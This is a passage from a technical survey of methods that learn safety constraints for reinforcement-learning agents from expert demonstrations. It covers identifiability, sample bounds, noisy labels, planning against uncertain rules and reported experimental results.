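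Under the statistical condition, the goal is only good behaviour on average, not identifying the cost. The condition assumes that the training tasks and the new tasks are independent draws from one distribution, and that the true constraint is on a finite list of candidates. The experts must respect the budget on average, and every candidate must be satisfiable by some policy. With enough training tasks, at least one constraint proposed during the game then very likely leads to policies that, averaged over new tasks, exceed the experts' true cost by at most (ε̄ + 3ε)T and fall short of their reward by at most 2εT. Here T is the length of a run, ε̄ is the error left when the game stops, and ε shrinks as the number of training tasks grows.

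The number of tasks needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, but with the inverse square of ε. By the inequality in the proof, the reward guarantee needs about 2,100 tasks for 1,000 candidates, an ε of 0.05 and 95% confidence, and the cost guarantee needs more. Because the cost guarantee is an average, it would permit frequent violations on a rare kind of task. The maze experiment did not test the constraint on an unseen task, because the learner had demonstrations of every task.

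### Combining demonstrated behaviour when rewards are unknown

Unlike Kim and colleagues, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) do not require known rewards in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*. They assume that several experts with different goals obey the same limits, and that each cost is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed or an indicator for leaving the road. The weights and limits are unknown.

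Each expert's policy has a list of average feature totals over a run, and every demonstrated list respects the limits. The cost of a weighted average of these lists is the same weighted average of their costs, so it also stays within the limits. Any policy whose feature totals equal such an average is therefore safe. Lindner and colleagues also prove that no larger set of policies is guaranteed to be safe, because any policy outside this set violates some constraint that fits all the demonstrations.

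In the running example, suppose the features are the number of steps in green, the number of steps in blue, and the number of early entries into blue. Ignoring discounting, nnn gives totals of (0, 0, 0), while ngb and gnb both give (1, 1, 0). The run ggb gives (2, 1, 0), which is not a mixture of those totals. But a policy that produces ggb, gbb and nnn with equal probability averages (1, 1, 0), so the method allows it. The method therefore limits the average number of green steps instead of banning a second green in every run. Early entries never occur under a permitted policy, because a count that is never negative can average zero only if it is always zero.

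The guarantee depends on the choice of features. Without the count of early entries, the forbidden run bgn has the same totals as ngb, so the method would accept bgn.

The set is safe but often too small. Lindner and colleagues show that the reward lost by staying inside it tends to zero as demonstrations accumulate, if the experts are optimal or nearly optimal and the new rewards come from the same distribution as the experts' rewards. They state these results for unchanged dynamics. The safety argument doesn't seem to require unchanged dynamics, because it uses only feature totals. If a policy's totals in the new environment fall inside the set, it satisfies the same limits. But it may not be possible to find such a policy, or one that earns much reward.

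Their experiments fit this reading. In 10-by-10 grids with limits on visits to certain cells, they learned the constraints from a robot that took a random action 20% of the time and tested them on one that never did. The method stayed safe, while an idealised imitator, which picked the best of the experts' own policies, became unsafe. But moving to a more reliable robot is easier than moving to a less reliable one. In a driving simulation, they learned constraints at a junction full of defensive drivers and tested them among aggressive ones. The method again stayed safe, partly by falling back on a controller that stopped before the junction whenever the search found no permitted policy. It needed about 200 demonstrations to earn a high reward.

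### What a reward needs in order to transfer

In *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) study a learner that knows the safety costs, the limits on them and the dynamics, and infers the expert's reward. This is the reverse of constraint learning. They examine when the inferred reward would still produce the right behaviour under slightly different dynamics and any limits on the costs.

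A learned rule keeps its meaning in a new environment only if the learner has recovered the expert's reward exactly, apart from a constant added everywhere. The theorem behind this result assumes that some policy satisfies the limits with a margin, that the expert is optimal for a reward in the learner's class, and that the objective includes a term, such as a bonus for varied behaviour, that makes the best policy unique and keeps every action in use. Transfer fails if the learner may consider any reward and there is more than one state.

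Part of the ambiguity arises because rewards can be shifted in the same way as the costs described above. On a dry floor, a learner cannot tell whether the expert values pressing the brake or ending up where the brake leaves it, but on ice the two rewards lead to different behaviour.

When a limit changes what the expert does, the demonstrations leave the reward more ambiguous. In one example, an expert chooses between two actions and may take the more rewarding one at most 75% of the time. That action has an advantage of 2 points, and without the limit the expert would take it 88% of the time. With the limit, any advantage above about 1.1 points produces the same 75%, so the demonstrations don't determine its size. Once the limit is removed, a policy with a learned advantage of 1.1 takes the action 75% of the time, and one with a learned advantage of 5 takes it more than 99% of the time.

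They propose restricting the rewards that the learner may consider, so that no combination of the allowed features can imitate a shift or a safety cost. They tested this on a 36-cell grid, with rewards either on the 20 boundary cells, which met this requirement, or on all 36, which did not. After they removed the safety limits, the shortfall in the expert's objective was practically zero with the boundary rewards and 0.0017 with the full set. When the learner had ignored the limits during training, the shortfalls were 0.29 and 0.59. They did not test changed dynamics.

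By analogy, a learned cost over raw states and actions would probably have to be just as exact to remain valid on a different robot. An automaton restricts the learner in much the way they recommend. If the cost can arise only on the step into "violated", the learner cannot assign part of it to braking. This restriction does not rule out the wrong rule in the slippery ramp example, because that rule is also a small automaton over the available labels.

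## How errors in the learned rule reach the trained policy

The rule "no ramp before green" was wrong in both buildings, but it led to violations only in the building where blue had a second door. An over-permissive rule causes harm when the agent trained under it can gain from the mistake. A simple inequality shows why training does not prevent this.

### The error inequality

When a run breaks the true rule, the learned rule either forbids its trace too or wrongly allows it. For any policy, therefore,

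P(run breaks the true rule) ≤ P(run breaks the learned rule) + P(learned rule wrongly allows the trace).

The two sides differ only by the runs that break the learned rule but obey the true one.

Training reduces violations of the learned rule because it penalizes them. In Cho and colleagues' peg task, most of the remaining violations were probably violations of the learned rule. Training does not penalize a trace that the learned rule wrongly allows, so a smaller budget or a heavier penalty has no effect on it.

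How often wrongly allowed traces occur depends on the policy. An expert who obeys the true rule never produces one, and an agent acting at random may produce very few. Suppose that 1% of random traces are wrongly allowed, and that each has a higher reward than any trace the true rule allows. An agent that samples 300 random traces and then repeats the best one has a 95% chance of repeating a violation. If the wrongly allowed traces had lower rewards than the others, the agent would not choose them, and the error in the rule would do no harm.

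### Three routes to a door

Suppose an agent loses one point per step and can reach a door by three routes:

- straight through blue, in 4 steps, of which the first is neutral;
- through green and then blue, in 8 steps;
- around blue, in 10 steps.

The table shows what the best policy does under three rules, first with no violations allowed and then with the agent allowed to break the rule it trains under in up to 10% of runs.

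| Rule used in training | Best route, no budget | Runs that break the true rule | Average steps, 10% budget | Runs that break the true rule, 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No blue before green (true rule)** | 8 steps | 0% | 7.6 | 10% |
| No blue on the first step | 4 steps | 100% | 4 | 100% |
| Never blue | 10 steps | 0% | 9.4 | 10% |

Under the rule "no blue on the first step", the agent breaks the true rule in every run, but its measured cost stays at zero, so a designer who looked only at the training record would think it was perfectly safe.

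When the agent must obey the over-strict rule, "never blue", it takes two extra steps. With the budget, it breaks the true rule in 10% of runs. The learned rule penalizes entering blue equally with or without a visit to green, so the agent uses its whole budget on the straight route, which saves six steps, and none on the route through green, which saves two. An over-strict rule therefore prevents violations of the true rule only to the extent that the agent obeys it.

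The violation rate under "no blue on the first step" also depends on how well the agent optimises. Suppose the agent chooses each route with probability proportional to e^(−β × steps), where a larger β means a stronger preference for short routes. With β at 0, the agent picks at random and breaks the true rule in 33% of runs. This rises to 84% with β at 0.5 and 98% with β at 1. A weakly trained agent could pass a safety test that a better-trained one would fail under the same rule.

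### What the demonstrations do bound

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they ignore finite-sample issues in their work on shared constraints. A standard argument partly addresses these issues for automata with a bounded number of states.

An automaton with three states and three labels has nine transitions, each with three possible destinations, and each state is either accepting or not, so there are 3⁹ × 2³ = 157,464 possible automata. If an automaton rejects at least a share ε of the expert's runs, the chance that it accepts 100 independent demonstrations is at most (1 − ε)¹⁰⁰. The chance that at least one such automaton accepts all 100 is therefore at most 157,464 × (1 − ε)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 0.05 when ε is 0.139. So with 95% confidence, every automaton that fits all 100 demonstrations rejects less than 15% of the expert's future runs. This bound holds however the learner chooses among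 them.

| Candidates | Number | Upper limit on rejected expert runs, 100 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Three-state safety automata (violation permanent) | 729 | 9.1% |
| All three-state automata | 157,464 | 13.9% |
| All four-state automata | 268,435,456 | 20.1% |

With 1,000 demonstrations the limit for all three-state automata falls to about 1.5%.

This bound helps guarantee reward. If the designer sets the budget at 15%, the expert's policy satisfies the learned constraint, so the best policy under that constraint earns at least as much as the expert on the same distribution of tasks. But the budget also appears in the error inequality, because it allows up to 15% of runs to break the learned rule, and in the worst case all of those runs also break the true rule.

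The bound does not cover over-permissive rules, since the automaton that allows everything rejects none of the expert's runs. It also does not cover over-strict rules that forbid only things the expert never does, such as the ban on a second visit to green.

The demonstrations limit how often an agent that stays close to the expert can break the true rule. Total variation distance measures this closeness as the largest difference between the probabilities two policies give to any set of traces. Since the expert never breaks the true rule, an agent at distance 0.05 from the expert breaks it in at most 5% of runs, whatever rule the learner inferred. In the three-route example, such an agent could take the straight route in 5% of runs and average 7.8 steps, against the expert's 8. The guarantee weakens as the agent departs from the expert. If nothing limits how far it departs, only judgements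 of its own runs, like those in Yifru and Baheri's method, can measure how often it breaks the true rule.

### Wrong labels

Faulty labels can make even a correct automaton as permissive as a wrong one, because the zone automaton permanently leaves "before green" the first time it reads g. If a detector falsely reports green on 1% of neutral steps, an agent that walks 50 neutral steps has a 39% chance of at least one false report, and the automaton then allows it to enter blue. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL*, a 2022 paper on reward machines, warns that label errors can make the agent's estimate of the machine's state diverge rapidly from the true state.

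Even an accurate detector gives weak evidence about rare events. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, work through a grid of 108 cells, two of which contain coffee machines. Their detector fires on 99% of visits to a coffee machine and stays silent on 99% of other steps. When it fires, the probability that the agent has found coffee is

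(0.99 × 2/108) / (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) ≈ 0.65.

For a single green cell on a floor of 100, the same calculation gives 0.5.

Optimisation makes this worse if the errors cluster in one place. Suppose the straight route and the route through green share their first cell, and bad lighting there makes the detector falsely report green half the time. An agent that waits in that cell for a false report and then crosses blue reaches the door in 5 steps on average, compared with 8 through green. It breaks the true rule in every run with no measured violations, even though the automaton is correct.

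Parac and colleagues replace each label with a probability and have the agent track a belief, the probability of being in each state of the machine. To learn the machine, they sample several possible label sequences from each uncertain trace and assign each sequence a penalty for misclassifying it. The learner minimizes the sum of the penalties it incurs and the machine's description length, so it can misclassify doubtful examples to keep the machine simple.

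Rare but real behaviour can then look like noise. Parac and colleagues note that a policy trained under a machine mostly produces near-optimal traces, so informative failures become scarce. They therefore generate extra examples from the current machine to preserve what it already encodes. They report that their method performs about as well as agents with hand-written machines and better than recurrent neural networks, which build their own memory of the run.

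Two of their assumptions matter for safety rules learned from experts. First, they assume the learner knows for certain whether each run succeeded, failed or remained incomplete, but expert demonstrations contain no failures. Second, they assume the probability of a label depends only on its own detector's current output. An agent using this second assumption would treat repeated false reports on the badly lit cell as independent evidence. It would assign probability 0.5 to having visited green after one report, and 0.97 after five.

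Wrong labels in the recordings also distort the learned rule. Fahim and colleagues' method looks for formulas that fit some lightly corrected version of each trace. They tested it on a rule that forbids a label at every step, using sample traces in which they had altered that label at the fourth step. An existing method learned the opposite rule, that the label must always hold. Their method learned only that the label must not hold at the first step. If the label is "in blue", the rule their method learned is the one that sent the agent straight to the door in 4 steps.

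In a second test, Fahim and colleagues used a rule for air conditioning: whenever a room is hot and occupied, the cooling must be on at the next step. In three of four tests their method learned "the cooling is on only when the room is occupied", which reverses the dependence. An agent that saves energy could satisfy this rule by never switching the cooling on. A learned formula can therefore be closer to the true one than the alternatives are and still permit the behaviour it was meant to prevent. Fahim and colleagues call their results preliminary.

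### When no route obeys the rule

Suppose a wall now blocks the 10-step route around blue. Under the true rule, the agent can still take the 8-step route, but under "never blue" it cannot reach the door.

The effect on the policy depends on how the designer enforces the learned rule. If a program blocks forbidden actions, the agent stands still. If the designer instead subtracts a fixed penalty of 5 for breaking the rule, the agent loses 4 + 5 = 9 points on the straight route and 8 + 5 = 13 on the route through green, so it takes the straight route and breaks the true rule in every run. No penalty makes the route through green better than the straight one, because the learned rule penalises both equally. If runs end after 20 steps, a penalty above 16 makes standing still the best choice. An algorithm that raises the penalty until the agent stays within its violation budget would also lead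 the agent to stand still, unless the budget allowed occasional crossings, in which case the agent would take the straight route each time it crossed.

If a learned rule accepts every demonstration and the environment stays the same, the demonstrated tasks remain possible because the expert's runs are still available. The rule can make a task impossible when the task is new, the floor has changed or the labels are wrong. Under the reversed formula in Fahim and colleagues' test, an agent that starts outside blue would break its learned rule on the first step.

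In Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, an earlier constraint-learning method called VICRL shows a similar pattern. On a simulated task in which a car-like robot presses buttons among hazards, VICRL reduced the safety cost by 88% compared with an unconstrained agent, but its reward was −14.12, against 14.11 for the human demonstrators. On a box-pushing task, its reward was −9.05, against 7.46 for the humans. Papadopoulos and Vouros attribute the low rewards to over-constraining. Poor policy training could also have contributed, since the results do not separate its effect from that of the learned constraint.

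### Planning against every rule that still fits

Choosing one rule ignores others that fit the demonstrations equally well. The learner could instead keep every rule that fits and train an agent to obey them all. If the true rule is among them, no trace that satisfies them all can break it, however hard the agent optimises.

This caution can force the agent to take a longer route. The three-state safety automata that fit the demonstrations nnn, ngb and gnb have only six traces of length three in common: nnn, nng, ngn, gnn, ngb and gnb. The true rule allows 14. One of the candidates is "nothing may follow a step in blue", so the agent may not cross blue on its way to a door, even after visiting green. It has to take the 10-step route, as it would under "never blue".

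One recording of the expert crossing blue after green would restore the 8-step route. Raising the cap on states instead restricts the agent further. With seven states, the candidates include the automaton that allows only the demonstrated traces and their beginnings, so the agent can do nothing except copy the expert.

The same difficulty occurs with rules about single states. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, treat runs with lower cost than the expert's as unsafe, as their later method for formulas does, and recover a set of states guaranteed to be forbidden. States outside that set may be forbidden too, so an agent that avoided only the set could still lower its cost by entering them.

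*Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (2020) describes the opposite problem, in which the states that are safe under every remaining candidate can form a tiny or disconnected region that may leave a robot with no path to its goal. The method therefore assigns each candidate a probability and uses these probabilities to plan. One of its two objectives is to reach the goal with the fewest expected violations. As the robot moves, it measures the constraint, updates the probabilities and plans again.

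That works for obstacles, which a robot can detect on approach. The zone rule is harder because nothing in the blue zone reveals whether an early entry broke a rule. A robot could update its belief only if a person or an alarm responded to the violation.

*Planning With Uncertain Specifications*, a 2019 paper on temporal-logic tasks, covers rules that depend on past events. In its motivating example, a teacher always places dishes on a table before cutlery, and this order could be a convention or a coincidence. The paper therefore represents the task as a probability distribution over several formulas and defines four criteria for satisfying that distribution.

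A later paper, *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020), applies this approach to a table with a fork, a bowl and a plate. Two formulas have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, and the behaviour that best matches both is to place the plate, then the bowl, and leave the fork alone. To find it, the program builds one decision problem whose state includes the agent's progress on every formula. For safety rules, this means running all the candidate automata side by side. Ten automata with three states each have up to 59,049 joint states, so a floor of 100 cells gives up to 5.9 million product states. Many of these may be unreachable, but the number still grows exponentially with the number of candidates.

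### Worst cases and weighted averages

When no plan satisfies every candidate rule, the designer has to decide how much each kind of error matters. Suppose the expert never enters blue in the recordings, so all three rules from the route table still fit. Let the loss be V if the plan breaks the true rule, and otherwise the number of steps it takes beyond the shortest route that the true rule allows.

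| Route | If the true rule is "no blue on the first step" | If it is "no blue before green" | If it is "never blue" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, 4 steps | 0 | V | V |
| Through green, 8 steps | 4 | 0 | V |
| Around, 10 steps | 6 | 2 | 0 |

An agent that minimises its worst possible loss goes around blue whenever V is above 6. An agent that minimises its average loss needs a probability for each rule. With probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, in the table's order, it takes the route through green for any V between 2 and 18, and goes around blue only when V is above 18. If a violation could injure someone, V is far above 18 and both agents go around blue. For smaller harms, minimising the average loss gives better performance, but it depends on probabilities that the demonstrations do not determine, as the scores under the second view showed.

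Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, develop the worst-case approach for rewards. They start from the set of all rewards that fit the available feedback, and a loss that measures how badly a decision would turn out under each one. They choose the decision whose largest loss over the set is smallest, whereas common practice is to pick an arbitrary reward from the set and treat it as true. They also report that largest loss, so the designer knows whether the feedback is good enough for the purpose.

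In one experiment, a simulated person named Alice values three kinds of items on a road, and a program must predict how strongly she prefers one driving policy to another. From six pieces of feedback, the program could tell only that the difference in the policies' value to her was between −0.62 and 1.02. It predicted the midpoint, 0.2, which could be wrong by at most 0.82. The true difference was 0.39. A prediction from an arbitrary reward function consistent with the feedback could have been wrong by up to 1.64.

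Their algorithm estimates differences between policies under rewards that depend on the state, the action and the time step, so it does not cover automata or the training of a safe policy. Still, reporting the worst case would be useful for learned safety rules. In the route example, the worst case would be 6 for the route around blue and V for the other two. The designer would then know that one more recording is worth collecting before the agent uses either of those two.

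### Learning without unsafe data

Two methods from 2026 avoid asking anyone to demonstrate a violation. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, generate the missing bad examples in a model:

1. A neural network learns from the expert's recordings how actions change the state.
2. The program takes short stretches of the recordings, alters the expert's actions at random and predicts the outcomes with the model.
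3. It keeps the altered stretches that earn more than the expert's, counting an estimate of the reward still available afterwards.
4. A second network learns a constraint that forbids these stretches, allows the expert's behaviour and explains why the expert did not improve its reward further.

Zhang and colleagues prove that under ideal conditions every stretch kept in the third step breaks the true constraint somewhere. Otherwise, the expert could have switched to that stretch, continued safely and earned more, so the expert's run would not have been the best. The proof requires a perfectly optimal expert, exact predictions and an exact estimate of the later reward. When these conditions fail, the program may label harmless behaviour as forbidden.

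In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the learned and true forbidden regions, as a share of the area that either one covers, averaged 0.707, against 0.425 for ICSDICE, an earlier method that also trains on recordings that may contain violations. For this comparison, every method marked the highest-scoring 15% of positions as forbidden, so the overlap depends more on where each method places the forbidden region than on its size. The table shows the share of time steps that broke the true constraint when a planner used the learned regions.

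| Maze | True constraint | ICSDICE | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 0.018 | 0.174 | 0.042 |
| Wide | 0.032 | 0.200 | 0.085 |
| Disk | 0.000 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Zigzag | 0.060 | 0.209 | 0.093 |

The planner broke the constraint in three mazes even when given the true region, because the controller that followed its path sometimes cut across corners. Part of each figure therefore comes from imperfect control.

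On five simulated robots, the method reduced violating steps by 34.6% to 96.8% compared with ICSDICE. The largest reduction was on a four-legged robot, from 87.5 to 2.8 violating steps per 1,000-step run. These figures don't show how many runs broke the rule. If one violation breaks the rule permanently, an average of 2.8 violating steps could mean that a few runs had many violations or that nearly every run broke the rule.

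A simpler experiment shows how errors of similar size can have different effects. The true constraint barred a four-legged robot from moving further back than position −3. With the form of the constraint given and only the number to learn, Zhang and colleagues' program estimated −2.05 from one recording, which is too strict by 0.95. ICSDICE estimated −3.99, which is too permissive by 0.99. If moving backwards earned reward, a robot trained under the first limit would lose some reward, but one trained under the second would move past −3 and violate the true constraint.

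Papadopoulos and Vouros's SafeQIL works without inferring a constraint. A classifier estimates how closely each state resembles those in the demonstrations. In unfamiliar states, the method penalizes the agent and limits the reward it can expect from there, using a similar demonstrated state as the reference. This encourages the agent to stay close to the expert and discourages high-reward shortcuts that no expert took, which are the traces an over-permissive rule would allow.

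They collected 40 human demonstrations for each of four simulated tasks. Cost measures unsafe behaviour, and the humans incurred none.

| Task | Cost, unconstrained agent | Cost, SafeQIL | Reward, SafeQIL | Reward, humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 49.15 | 34.22 | 5.27 | 11.39 |
| Circle within boundaries | 392.20 | 29.28 | 27.06 | 24.28 |
| Press buttons | 299.27 | 70.11 | −3.81 | 14.11 |
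| Push a box | 245.36 | 57.20 | −0.62 | 7.46 |

SafeQIL lowered the cost on every task but stayed far above the humans' zero cost, and its reward was negative on the last two tasks. Its result on the button task varied widely, with a standard deviation of 72.96 across three training runs. On the circling task, VICRL did better, with a cost of 5.49 at almost the same reward. SafeQIL needs no unsafe demonstrations, but it learns by acting in the environment, so the agent may still behave unsafely during training.

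Like the one-class decision trees under the first view, both methods ignore history, so they cannot express the zone rule unless someone adds a record of past visits to green. Without that record, Zhang and colleagues' second network must both allow and forbid the blue cells, because both the expert and the higher-reward altered stretches cross them. SafeQIL would treat those cells as safe however the agent reached them.
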